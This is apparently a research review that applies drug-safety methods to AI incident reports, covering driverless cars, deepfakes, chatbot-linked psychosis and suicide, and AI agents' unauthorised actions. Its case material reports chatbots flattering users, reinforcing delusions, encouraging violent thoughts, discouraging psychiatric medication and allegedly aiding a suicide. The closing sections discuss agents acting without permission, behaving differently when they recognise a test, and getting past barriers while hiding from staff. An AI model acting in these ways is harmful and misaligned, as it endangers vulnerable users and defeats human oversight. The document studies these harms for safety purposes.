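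The suspension of Cruise, a driverless taxi company, is a clearer example. Cruise stopped operating after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and its collisions in the official record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the press-based series, the average number of incidents rose over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to heavier media coverage. Someone relying on the AIID might have concluded that the suspension made driverless cars more dangerous.

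Some incidents in the sample also seem to be miscategorized. One concerns directions from Waze, a navigation app, during a wildfire, and another concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driving software. None of the 75 incidents has the highest severity rating, although well-known fatal crashes occurred in 2016 and 2018. Abraham and colleagues explain that they had to use a rating intended for national-security impact.

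### Dividing incidents by miles driven

A rise in incidents can mean that a technology has become more dangerous or only that more people are using it. The DMV's mileage records can help separate these explanations. From December 2020 to November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the AIID recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles.

The monthly number of incidents was almost flat over this period. The rate per million miles fell by an average of 0.023 a month, which Abraham and colleagues say suggests that growing use rather than growing danger accounts for the incidents. Their result is too uncertain to support this, because the p-value of 0.274 implies a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.065 a month to a rise of about 0.019. Over four years, the rate could have fallen by about three incidents per million miles or risen by almost one.

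The rate also divides incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone. If a company expands in Texas and has more incidents there, the rate rises even if its cars are as safe as before. Abraham and colleagues note that human drivers have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, but caution against a direct comparison because the AIID includes near misses and software faults that the police would never record. The DMV's collision reports would be a better numerator, since they come from the same companies and roads as the mileage.

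### Deepfakes without a mileage record

Most AI products have no equivalent of an official mileage record. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues instead used stars on GitHub, a software-sharing website where users star projects they like or want to find again. They added up the stars for eight deepfake tools, halving the weight of each star every 24 months because tools become outdated. They also used Google searches for "deepfake" to estimate media attention.

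Their model predicts the number of incidents in a month from

log(expected incidents) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × media attention + log(exposure),

where t is time and exposure is the weighted number of stars. They then looked for sudden changes in the gap between actual and expected incidents. They found a lasting rise in March 2022, about a year before the raw numbers surged, and concluded that deepfake harm had become endemic.

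The terms in t and t² let the expected number follow a smooth upward curve, so part of any steady increase in harm is removed before the search for a break begins. The remaining departure from that curve is hard to interpret as the level of risk. The date of the break is also uncertain. In a separate check, halving the weight of old stars every six or 12 months put the break in February 2022, while the original interval of 24 months put it in September 2021, six months earlier than in the main analysis.

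GitHub stars are a weak measure of use. A person can star a tool and never run it, and a fraudster can use a commercial service that is not on GitHub. Between February and September 2025, the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most of any period, but the adjusted risk was close to its historical average because stars had also grown. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky per use or stars had simply increased faster than incidents.

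Their strongest claim about policy rests on very few incidents. They report that adjusted risk fell sharply after TikTok changed its deepfake policy in August 2020, with a p-value of 0.002 after correction for multiple tests. They compared the three months before the change with the three months after. At the time, the AIID was recording about 0.2 or 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so each period would have contained about one. A difference of one or two news stories cannot show that the policy worked, whatever the p-value.

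### Would an expert panel do better?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics from an incident database cannot by themselves identify the phase of a harm. They propose that expert panels decide, using the statistics and their knowledge of the technology. To show why this is needed, they cite a post on the AIID's blog, which said that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues argue that if people will treat an editor's remark as a scientific finding, it would be better to have a proper procedure for making such statements.

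To show what a panel could do, the paper works through the driverless-car incidents without the official data. It first sets aside Tesla's supervised cars and the few small tests outside California. It assumes that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so the number of incidents should mainly follow miles driven. It then checks the reports for signs of expansion or withdrawal and picks out three events: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival by June 2022, and its departure after the October 2023 crash. According to the paper, these events are enough to identify two of the changes that matter most for policy.

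This is a reasonable way to read the reports, and it avoids mistaking news coverage of Cruise's suspension for a rise in risk. But it assumes an answer to the question the panel is meant to settle. If experts assume that cars do not become more dangerous per mile, they will attribute any rise in incidents to more driving, even one caused by a faulty software update. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning identifies changes in where companies operate, but not in the underlying risk.

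The researchers also did the reasoning themselves, without a panel, and the same paper contains the official figures. A fair test would give the incident reports to several experts who had not seen the DMV data, ask each to assign the phases separately, and calculate kappa against the official series. It would also show how often the experts agreed with one another about the state of a whole industry, which needs testing because drug assessors often disagree about single cases.

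### Suicides expected by coincidence among chatbot users

Observed-to-expected analysis avoids the need for a comparison group, because it uses the background rate of the harm. Suppose that 1.2 billion people use a chatbot every week and that nine in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, which is close to the worldwide rate. If chatbots had no effect on suicide, the expected number of deaths among their users would be

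1,200,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 108,000 a year.

That is about 2,100 suicides a week among people who had recently used a chatbot. A news story about one such death, or even 50, does not by itself show that chatbots cause suicide.

Counting only deaths soon after a conversation would still include coincidences. If each person had one conversation a week, at a time unrelated to their risk, about 12 people a week would die within an hour of using a chatbot by coincidence, or about 640 a year. The true number could be much higher, because someone in a crisis may turn to a chatbot for help. This resembles confounding by indication in drug reports, since the distress would be the reason for the conversation and not its result.

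The calculation assumes that chatbot users have the same suicide risk as the world's population. Users may be younger, richer or lonelier, and suicide rates differ widely between countries and age groups. The calculation also assumes that each of the 1.2 billion users is a different person, although one person may have several accounts. Raising or lowering the background rate by one suicide per 100,000 people changes the expected number of deaths by 12,000.

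A company could misuse the same figures to claim that chatbots protect people. Suppose journalists and courts identify 50 suicides in a year in which a chatbot may have played a part. The ratio of observed to expected deaths is then 50/108,000, or about 0.0005. It is this low because almost none of the 108,000 deaths would be reported as AI incidents, since nobody would connect them with a chatbot. Even if chatbots doubled the risk of suicide, the ratio would exceed 1 only if reports covered more than half of all suicides among users.

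A smaller effect would be even harder to detect. If chatbots raised the risk by 5%, they would cause 5,400 extra deaths a year, but an error of 0.5 suicides per 100,000 people in the background rate would change the expected number of deaths by 6,000. A 5% reduction in risk would be just as hard to detect.

The total therefore doesn't settle whether chatbots cause deaths, but it does show that a death after chatbot use is weak evidence of causation if nothing else is known about it. A log in which a chatbot gives a suicidal person instructions for suicide or discourages them from seeking help is much stronger evidence, just as finding a vaccine's virus in a patient's spinal fluid can be much stronger evidence that the vaccine caused an illness. An assessor still has to judge whether the person would have died anyway.

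### Which sectors have usable denominators?

California's driverless-car records come closest to what a safety analyst needs, because companies must report both collisions and mileage. Other sectors have only part of this information.

| Sector | Where reports of harm come from | Measure of use | What an analyst can calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars tested in California | Mandatory collision reports | Mandatory mileage reports | Collisions per million miles |
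| AI medical devices | MAUDE, with mandatory reports from manufacturers | None in MAUDE | Shares of reports, but no rates |
| Chatbots | News, lawsuits and voluntary reports | Total users, if companies publish them | A rough number of coincidental cases |
| Deepfakes | Mainly news | GitHub stars | Changes in reporting relative to interest in the tools |

Even for cars, a fair comparison would need mileage for each type of road and each software version, not just total miles. A company that moves its fleet from quiet suburbs to busy city streets may have more collisions per mile without any change in its software.

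The companies that run AI systems often have better usage figures than the public does. A hospital could count the scans its software has read, and an employer could count the applications its hiring tool has ranked. Chatbot companies could count conversations by model version, although counting those that involve suicidal thoughts would need a classifier with a known error rate. No current rule requires it, but regulators could ask that each serious incident report include the number of uses, broken down by version. This would cost most companies little and would let a regulator distinguish ten failures in 1,000 scans from ten failures in ten million.

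## How could incident reports be combined with experiments on AI systems?

Psychosis and suicidal crises linked to chatbots are a good test of how to combine incident reports with experiments, because researchers have studied them through news reports, patients, clinical records, chat logs and experiments. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions, which are beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. "AI psychosis" is a popular label for delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use, not a recognised diagnosis. Delusions are far more common than hallucinations in reports of AI psychosis (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*).

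### News reports

For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News for articles about specific people who had a psychiatric crisis around the time they used a chatbot. They found 71 articles, published between September 2025 and January 2026, about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, 35 reported a suicide and 12 a psychiatric admission.

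Those are counts of articles, although the review's abstract calls them cases, so the review doesn't show what share of the 36 people died. For the same reason, its finding that 19 of 21 articles about minors described fatal outcomes reflects what newspapers cover more than the danger to teenagers.

Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 articles, and police or medical records in only one. Just four of all 71 articles mentioned another possible explanation, and more than half gave no information about the person's psychiatric history. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned lawsuits. A lawsuit can make a chat log public, but the family's lawyers may choose which messages the public sees.

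For a drug, reports like these would be a reason to investigate. Some of the logs could help an assessor judge causation in individual cases, but nobody can calculate the frequency of such incidents from cases that journalists selected.

The medical literature has counting problems too. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) describes its material as 35 reported instances, but these are 35 publications, including opinion articles, a survey of 1,004 students, the review by Chung and colleagues, and the bromide case, in which the psychosis had a chemical cause. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual.

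### Two patients with competing causes

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but no history of psychosis or mania. After a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call, she started using ChatGPT, partly to find out whether her dead brother, a software engineer, had left behind an AI version of himself. During another sleepless night, ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, convinced she could communicate with him.

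Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic treatment but came back three months later. The relapse looks like a positive rechallenge until one compares the two episodes:

| | First episode | Second episode |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | A 36-hour deficit, then another sleepless night | Limited sleep because of air travel |
| Stimulant (methylphenidate) | Taking it | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic | None | Stopped after she left hospital |
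| Chatbot | GPT-4o, which encouraged the belief | GPT-5, which she found harder to manipulate |
| Hospital stay | Seven days | Three days |

As an illustration, ChatGPT's role in the first episode scores 3, or "possible", on the Naranjo scale. It gets two points for timing, one for improvement and one for objective evidence, and loses one for other possible causes. The relapse should not count as a positive rechallenge, because poor sleep and the stimulant returned along with the chatbot. Counting it would raise the total to 5, or "probable". The second set of delusions also arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, which Pierre and colleagues take as some evidence that its role was coincidental.

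They are more confident about the content of the first delusion, because the chat logs convinced them that ChatGPT had helped to form it and had not merely featured in it, as a television might. Without ChatGPT, she might still have become psychotic that night but believed something else. The evidence that ChatGPT shaped her delusion is therefore stronger than the evidence that it caused her psychosis.

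*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a British man in his 30s who took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept for about five hours over six nights. He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. He gave the doctors a complete transcript of a long conversation with ChatGPT, in which it praised his insights and played down the possibility that he was manic. The hospital restricted his chatbot use and treated him with olanzapine during the same stay, so his recovery does not show which possible cause was responsible. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely explanation.

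Another possible harm is that ChatGPT contributed to the man's refusal of olanzapine in the emergency department. He said a chatbot's advice had influenced him, and the transcript shows ChatGPT discouraging the drug. This link is better documented than the one between ChatGPT and his psychosis, but "probable" is the highest reasonable grade because he might have refused the drug anyway. He stopped olanzapine again weeks later, with no report that a chatbot had advised it.

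Abesadze and colleagues summarise a similar case, in which a 19-year-old with a first episode of psychosis did not take his tablets properly after a chatbot supported his fear that all chemicals are poisons. He improved after doctors switched him to a long-acting injection and helped him rebuild social support. Two cases are very few, but refusing treatment on a chatbot's advice is a more specific event than psychosis, and a transcript can show whether the chatbot gave that advice.

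### Clinical records from Denmark and Tennessee

To estimate frequency, researchers need a defined group of people. In the study that the OECD's monitor listed as an incident, a Danish team searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. The search found 126 patients, and two assessors judged the notes on 38 of them compatible with harm from chatbot use. Eleven of these cases mainly involved delusions, six suicidality or self-harm, and five eating disorders.

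The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, and the 11 with delusions are 0.02%. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, calls the cases the tip of the iceberg because staff did not always record chatbot use. But the count could also be too high, because the assessors could not know whether some patients would have been just as ill without a chatbot.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The researchers started with 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. They searched for AI-related words, kept only patients with a psychotic disorder, then read the notes and found 73 who had used AI or had delusions about it. According to the notes, chatbot use had worsened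 psychosis in 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI in neutral ways, such as looking for recipes.

The 28 patients are 0.013% of everyone in care. The Danish figure for delusions, 0.02%, is a fairer comparison than OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Bergson and colleagues say the Vanderbilt figure converges with OpenAI's, but OpenAI counts users who seem unwell in one week for any reason, while the Vanderbilt figure covers patients whose notes implicate a chatbot over more than three years. Neither the Vanderbilt study nor the Danish one gives the risk to chatbot users, because nobody recorded how many of the patients used chatbots.

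Most of the evidence from Vanderbilt concerns people who were already becoming ill. Raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients, become the object of a delusion in six, and triggered new symptoms in only three previously healthy people. Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the neutral users. Early psychosis may be a vulnerable period. Doctors may also ask more questions when a patient first falls ill, and so hear about the chatbot more often.

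Of the 28 cases, 24 entered the notes after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. This fits the suspicion that GPT-4o's flattery was harmful, but that period made up more than half of the time studied, and chatbots were becoming more popular. Bergson and colleagues accept that their study's design cannot establish causation.

### Did the illness come before the heavy chatbot use?

Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that already vulnerable people turn to chatbots more, and that the chatbots then worsen their condition. The scoping review notes that people in a first psychotic episode often search the internet for explanations of their strange experiences, and a chatbot can now take the place of a search engine. Heavy chatbot use would then be common in early psychosis even if it did no harm.

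Chat logs can help because they record who said what first. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 users whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them. A language model labelled the messages, and it agreed with the researchers (kappa 0.57) nearly as well as they agreed with one another (0.61). More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed excessive agreement or flattery (sycophancy). When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

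These logs show what can happen in a harmful conversation, but not how often it happens. The users came forward because of harm, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. They also had no comparison group of ordinary users, so they couldn't tell whether conversations that end well contain just as much flattery.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) tests the direction of influence between user and chatbot on what appear to be the same logs. Its full statistical model lets delusional messages from the user and the chatbot influence each other. A simpler version removes the chatbot's influence on the user, as if the chatbot only echoed the user's existing beliefs. The full model fitted the messages much better, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 on three degrees of freedom.

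This is good evidence against the idea that influence ran only from user to chatbot. It doesn't show what started the delusions, and something unrecorded, such as worsening sleep loss, could still explain part of the pattern. The data also cover only 19 people, despite including hundreds of thousands of messages.

### Tests of replies to delusional messages

Researchers can study a chatbot's behaviour without waiting for a case involving a patient. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen and colleagues wrote 79 messages containing psychotic symptoms and 79 neutral ones of similar length and style. They gave all 158 messages to three versions of ChatGPT on 28 and 29 August 2025. Clinicians then rated the 474 replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had written each one.

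Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports that, for the free version of ChatGPT, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for psychotic messages as for neutral ones. The difference in how often bad replies occurred would be smaller than the difference in odds. For example, if 2% of replies to neutral messages had been less than fully appropriate, the figure for psychotic messages would be about 47%. The paid version, GPT-5 Auto, did better, with odds nine times as high for psychotic messages.

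The test is evidence about mechanism because it shows that ChatGPT often failed to respond to psychotic symptoms as a clinician would want, but it doesn't show whether any of the replies would have made a patient worse. It also used only single messages. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) notes that harmful conversations can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. It cites a 40-turn OpenAI test on suicide and self-harm, in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave a smaller share of desirable replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable. A short test could have missed this difference.

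*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) examines why agreement might be harmful by simulating a perfectly rational user who talks to a chatbot biased towards agreement. Even this user could become highly confident in a false belief. Restricting the chatbot to factual statements reduced the problem but did not remove it, presumably because the chatbot could still choose facts that supported the user's belief. Despite the word "cause" in the title, a simulation can only show that agreement could have this effect.

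*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) provides some evidence from human participants, who tried to discover a hidden rule with help from an AI agent. A popular chatbot's default replies made participants more confident but brought them no closer to the right answer.

### Randomised trials and evidence of benefit

Random assignment removes the problem of reverse causation, because participants do not choose which chatbot they use. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one less ready to agree. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and their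 willingness to repair the relationship was about half a point lower.

This shows that sycophantic replies can make people surer of themselves, which is evidence of general causation, but for a much milder outcome than psychosis. The participants discussed fairly minor conflicts, and nobody knows whether the effect on a developing delusion would be larger or smaller. Cheng and colleagues also found that participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that relied on user ratings to detect this harm could therefore miss it, or make it worse by training its models on those ratings.

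*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest trial, in which 981 adults were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using it is better or worse than not using it.

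In a trial by Fang and colleagues, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. But they chose how long to talk, so worsening loneliness could have led to heavier use. The analysis adjusted for how lonely they were at the start, but that only partly solves the problem.

The trial was also far too small to study psychosis. If, for illustration, 30 in every 100,000 people had a first psychotic episode each year, only about 0.02 cases would be expected among 981 people in four weeks. The average participant used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user for 28 minutes, whereas some case reports describe use lasting whole nights.

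Chatbots may help people too. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than on a waiting list. Chung and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found short-term reductions in depression and anxiety. It also found that the trials did not monitor adverse events systematically. In the Danish notes, 32 patients used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or relieve loneliness.

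A treatment can help most of its users and still seriously harm a few, so evidence of benefit doesn't refute the case reports. A regulator would still need to consider that evidence before restricting chatbots, because some people would lose support they value.

### Validation, prioritisation and assessment

To validate a signal here, European drug regulators would have to define the harm more narrowly than "mental illness" and name the product. Most of the evidence concerns ChatGPT, particularly GPT-4o, and may not apply to newer models or other companies' chatbots.

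The suspicion that chatbots worsen existing or emerging delusions would pass validation easily. Clinicians in several countries have described cases, some with chat logs, and experiments support a plausible mechanism. There is much less evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people, but three such patients at Vanderbilt and the case that Pierre and colleagues describe are enough to justify a closer look.

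Suicide would also pass. Morrin and colleagues describe a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025 after sending ChatGPT more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT allegedly gave him instructions and offered to help with a suicide note. An authentic log would show what ChatGPT did, but not whether he would have died without the chatbot.

Suicide would get the highest priority because the harm is irreversible and some of the people who died were minors. Delusions would get nearly as high a priority. Shah and Morrin note that OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% amounts to 560,000 users a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. This is a measure of how many vulnerable people a faulty model could reach, not of how many a chatbot has harmed.

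The table gives a possible outcome of the assessment. The statuses are an illustration, and no regulator has issued them.

| Suspected harm | Status | What would strengthen it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening of existing or emerging delusions | Causal link likely, frequency unknown | Fewer relapses among patients randomly assigned to a less sycophantic chatbot | No difference in a large trial of this kind |
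| Psychosis in previously healthy people | Causal link unproven | Cases with full logs and no drugs, sleep loss or earlier symptoms | No change in first episodes after a model becomes more or less sycophantic |
| Suicide | Causal link plausible, frequency unknown, highest priority | Independent review of complete logs, and a population study | Logs showing that chatbots usually directed these people to help |
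| Refusal of treatment on a chatbot's advice | Under observation | More cases with transcripts and prescription records | Similar refusal rates among patients who don't use chatbots |

The first status is open to dispute. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the evidence on AI-associated psychosis cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen it. Østergaard agrees that a causal link is difficult to prove but argues that researchers know enough to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness.

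"Likely" seems fair because different kinds of evidence support different parts of the explanation. Randomised experiments show that sycophancy can strengthen beliefs, and logs show chatbots endorsing patients' delusions. The analysis of 19 users suggests that users and chatbots influence each other. The last step has the weakest support, because no controlled study has shown that endorsing a delusion prolongs or worsens the illness.

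Developers can act before they have that proof, because they can make a chatbot less sycophantic without withdrawing it. Such changes still need testing. Morrin and colleagues warn against assuming it is harmless for a chatbot to end a conversation abruptly when a user mentions suicide, since psychotherapy patients whose treatment ends too soon tend to do worse.

### A possible procedure for AI

Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians report suspected cases, that patients donate their transcripts, and that researchers link these to hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. Researchers could then invite some of these patients to join supervised experiments with different chatbot settings. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard also starts with case reports from clinics.

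The following procedure extends their proposal with methods from drug safety. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Clinicians report suspected cases with the transcript, the model version, and details of sleep, drugs and earlier symptoms.
2. Assessors grade separately whether the chatbot influenced the person and whether that influence caused the harm. They replay key points of the conversation on the original model if they can.
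3. Researchers turn those key points into test conversations, add neutral ones for comparison, and run them many times on each version of the model.
4. Volunteers talk to the current model or a corrected one, chosen at random. Researchers measure how certain they are of their beliefs, whether they will consider contrary evidence, and how they sleep that night.
5. If the correction seems safe, the company introduces it for a random half of users first, and independent researchers compare health outcomes in the two halves.
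6. Clinicians keep reporting cases, in case the correction fails or causes a new problem.

A simple formula shows how the steps fit together:

expected harms = risky conversations × share with a harmful reply × chance that such a reply causes harm.

Suppose that a million conversations a month involve delusions and that the chatbot reinforces the delusion in 20% of them. If one in 1,000 of those replies makes someone's illness worse, the chatbot harms 200 people a month. If the chance is one in 100,000, it harms two. Researchers can estimate the number of conversations from company data and the rate of reinforcement from tests, but they can learn how often a reply makes someone's illness worse only by following real people.

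The tests would be useful even if nobody knew the third number. If a corrected model reinforced delusions in 5% of conversations instead of 20%, the expected harm would fall by three-quarters, provided the other two numbers stayed the same. They might change, for example, if a less agreeable chatbot led some users to switch to a more agreeable rival.

Step 5 avoids reverse causation because users would not choose their version, but it would require millions of users. Suppose again that 30 in 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, and that the old model raises this rate by 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in three months, researchers would need about 5.8 million users in each half, with complete health records. The largest chatbot companies have that many users, but not their medical records. Linking the two would raise serious privacy problems, and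 Morrin and colleagues want informed consent, secure research environments and strict limits on access.

Tests based on known incidents also become less useful over time. Morrin and colleagues note that once developers train a model on a fixed set of test messages, its results on that set no longer show how it handles new ones. Researchers could keep some test conversations secret and base others on each new group of cases. Testers would then use the reports to decide what to look for and the tests to find out whether a fault affects one unusual conversation or thousands.

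### Unauthorised actions by AI agents

Incident reports and experiments are easier to combine when they concern AI agents that act without permission, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published rates of such behaviour in tests. Investigators can compare these rates with incidents in companies' logs.

When an AI agent takes an unauthorised action, the action may itself be the harm, so a test can reproduce nearly the whole event in a simulation. A chatbot test can measure only the reply, because the harm happens later in a person's life. Testers can count how many of the agent's runs include the action, which gives a rate with a known denominator. They also decide which tasks the agent receives, so reverse causation isn't a concern.

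The rate of misbehaviour in a test can differ from the rate in ordinary use. Testers often choose situations that encourage misbehaviour, and they may switch off safeguards that customers use. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises the test. Developers could check for these differences by recording how often similar situations occur in ordinary use and what agents do in them. A large gap between the two rates would mean that the test is unrealistic, that safeguards are working, or that incidents are missing from the logs.

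### Harms that have never occurred

The drug-safety method starts with reports, so it is weak when nobody has yet suffered the harm. An AI system could contribute to an unprecedented disaster with no earlier sign of it in an incident database. The absence of reports would therefore be weak reassurance. By the rule of three, ten million agent runs without a disaster are consistent with a rate of up to three in ten million. If companies ran the same agents a billion times, there could be as many as 300 disasters. Even that limit assumes that future systems resemble past ones, and a more capable model may do things that earlier models could not.

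The reply is that near misses and experiments must then carry the weight. Investigators can divide the imagined disaster into steps and estimate each one separately. Suppose that tests show an agent attempting a dangerous action in one of every 1,000 runs. One attempt in 50 gets past the technical barriers, and staff fail to stop one in 20 of those in time. The chance of a disaster in each run is then

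1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1 in 1,000,000,

or ten expected disasters in ten million runs, although none has happened so far.

The multiplication is correct only if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. An agent skilled enough to get past the barriers may also be good at hiding from staff. If staff fail to stop half of such agents instead of one in 20, the expected number rises from ten to 100. Testing each safeguard separately could miss this, so some experiments need to simulate the whole sequence.

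The company can use near misses to check the estimates before anyone is hurt. In the example, ten million runs should produce 10,000 attempts, 200 of which get past the barriers. If the company finds in its logs that 2,000 got past them, the estimates from the tests were too low.

This check requires companies to record attempts that their safeguards stopped. The AI Incident Database usually leaves these out, and California's law covers harmless events only if a model deceived its developer.

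Some imagined disasters will have no near misses either, and experiments may be too dangerous or unrealistic to run in full. An estimate would then depend on expert judgement about steps that nobody has observed. Drug regulators have a partial precedent in the laboratory and animal tests that companies run before giving a new medicine to people. Those tests can justify stopping a drug that has never harmed a patient, but they sometimes miss dangers or raise false alarms.
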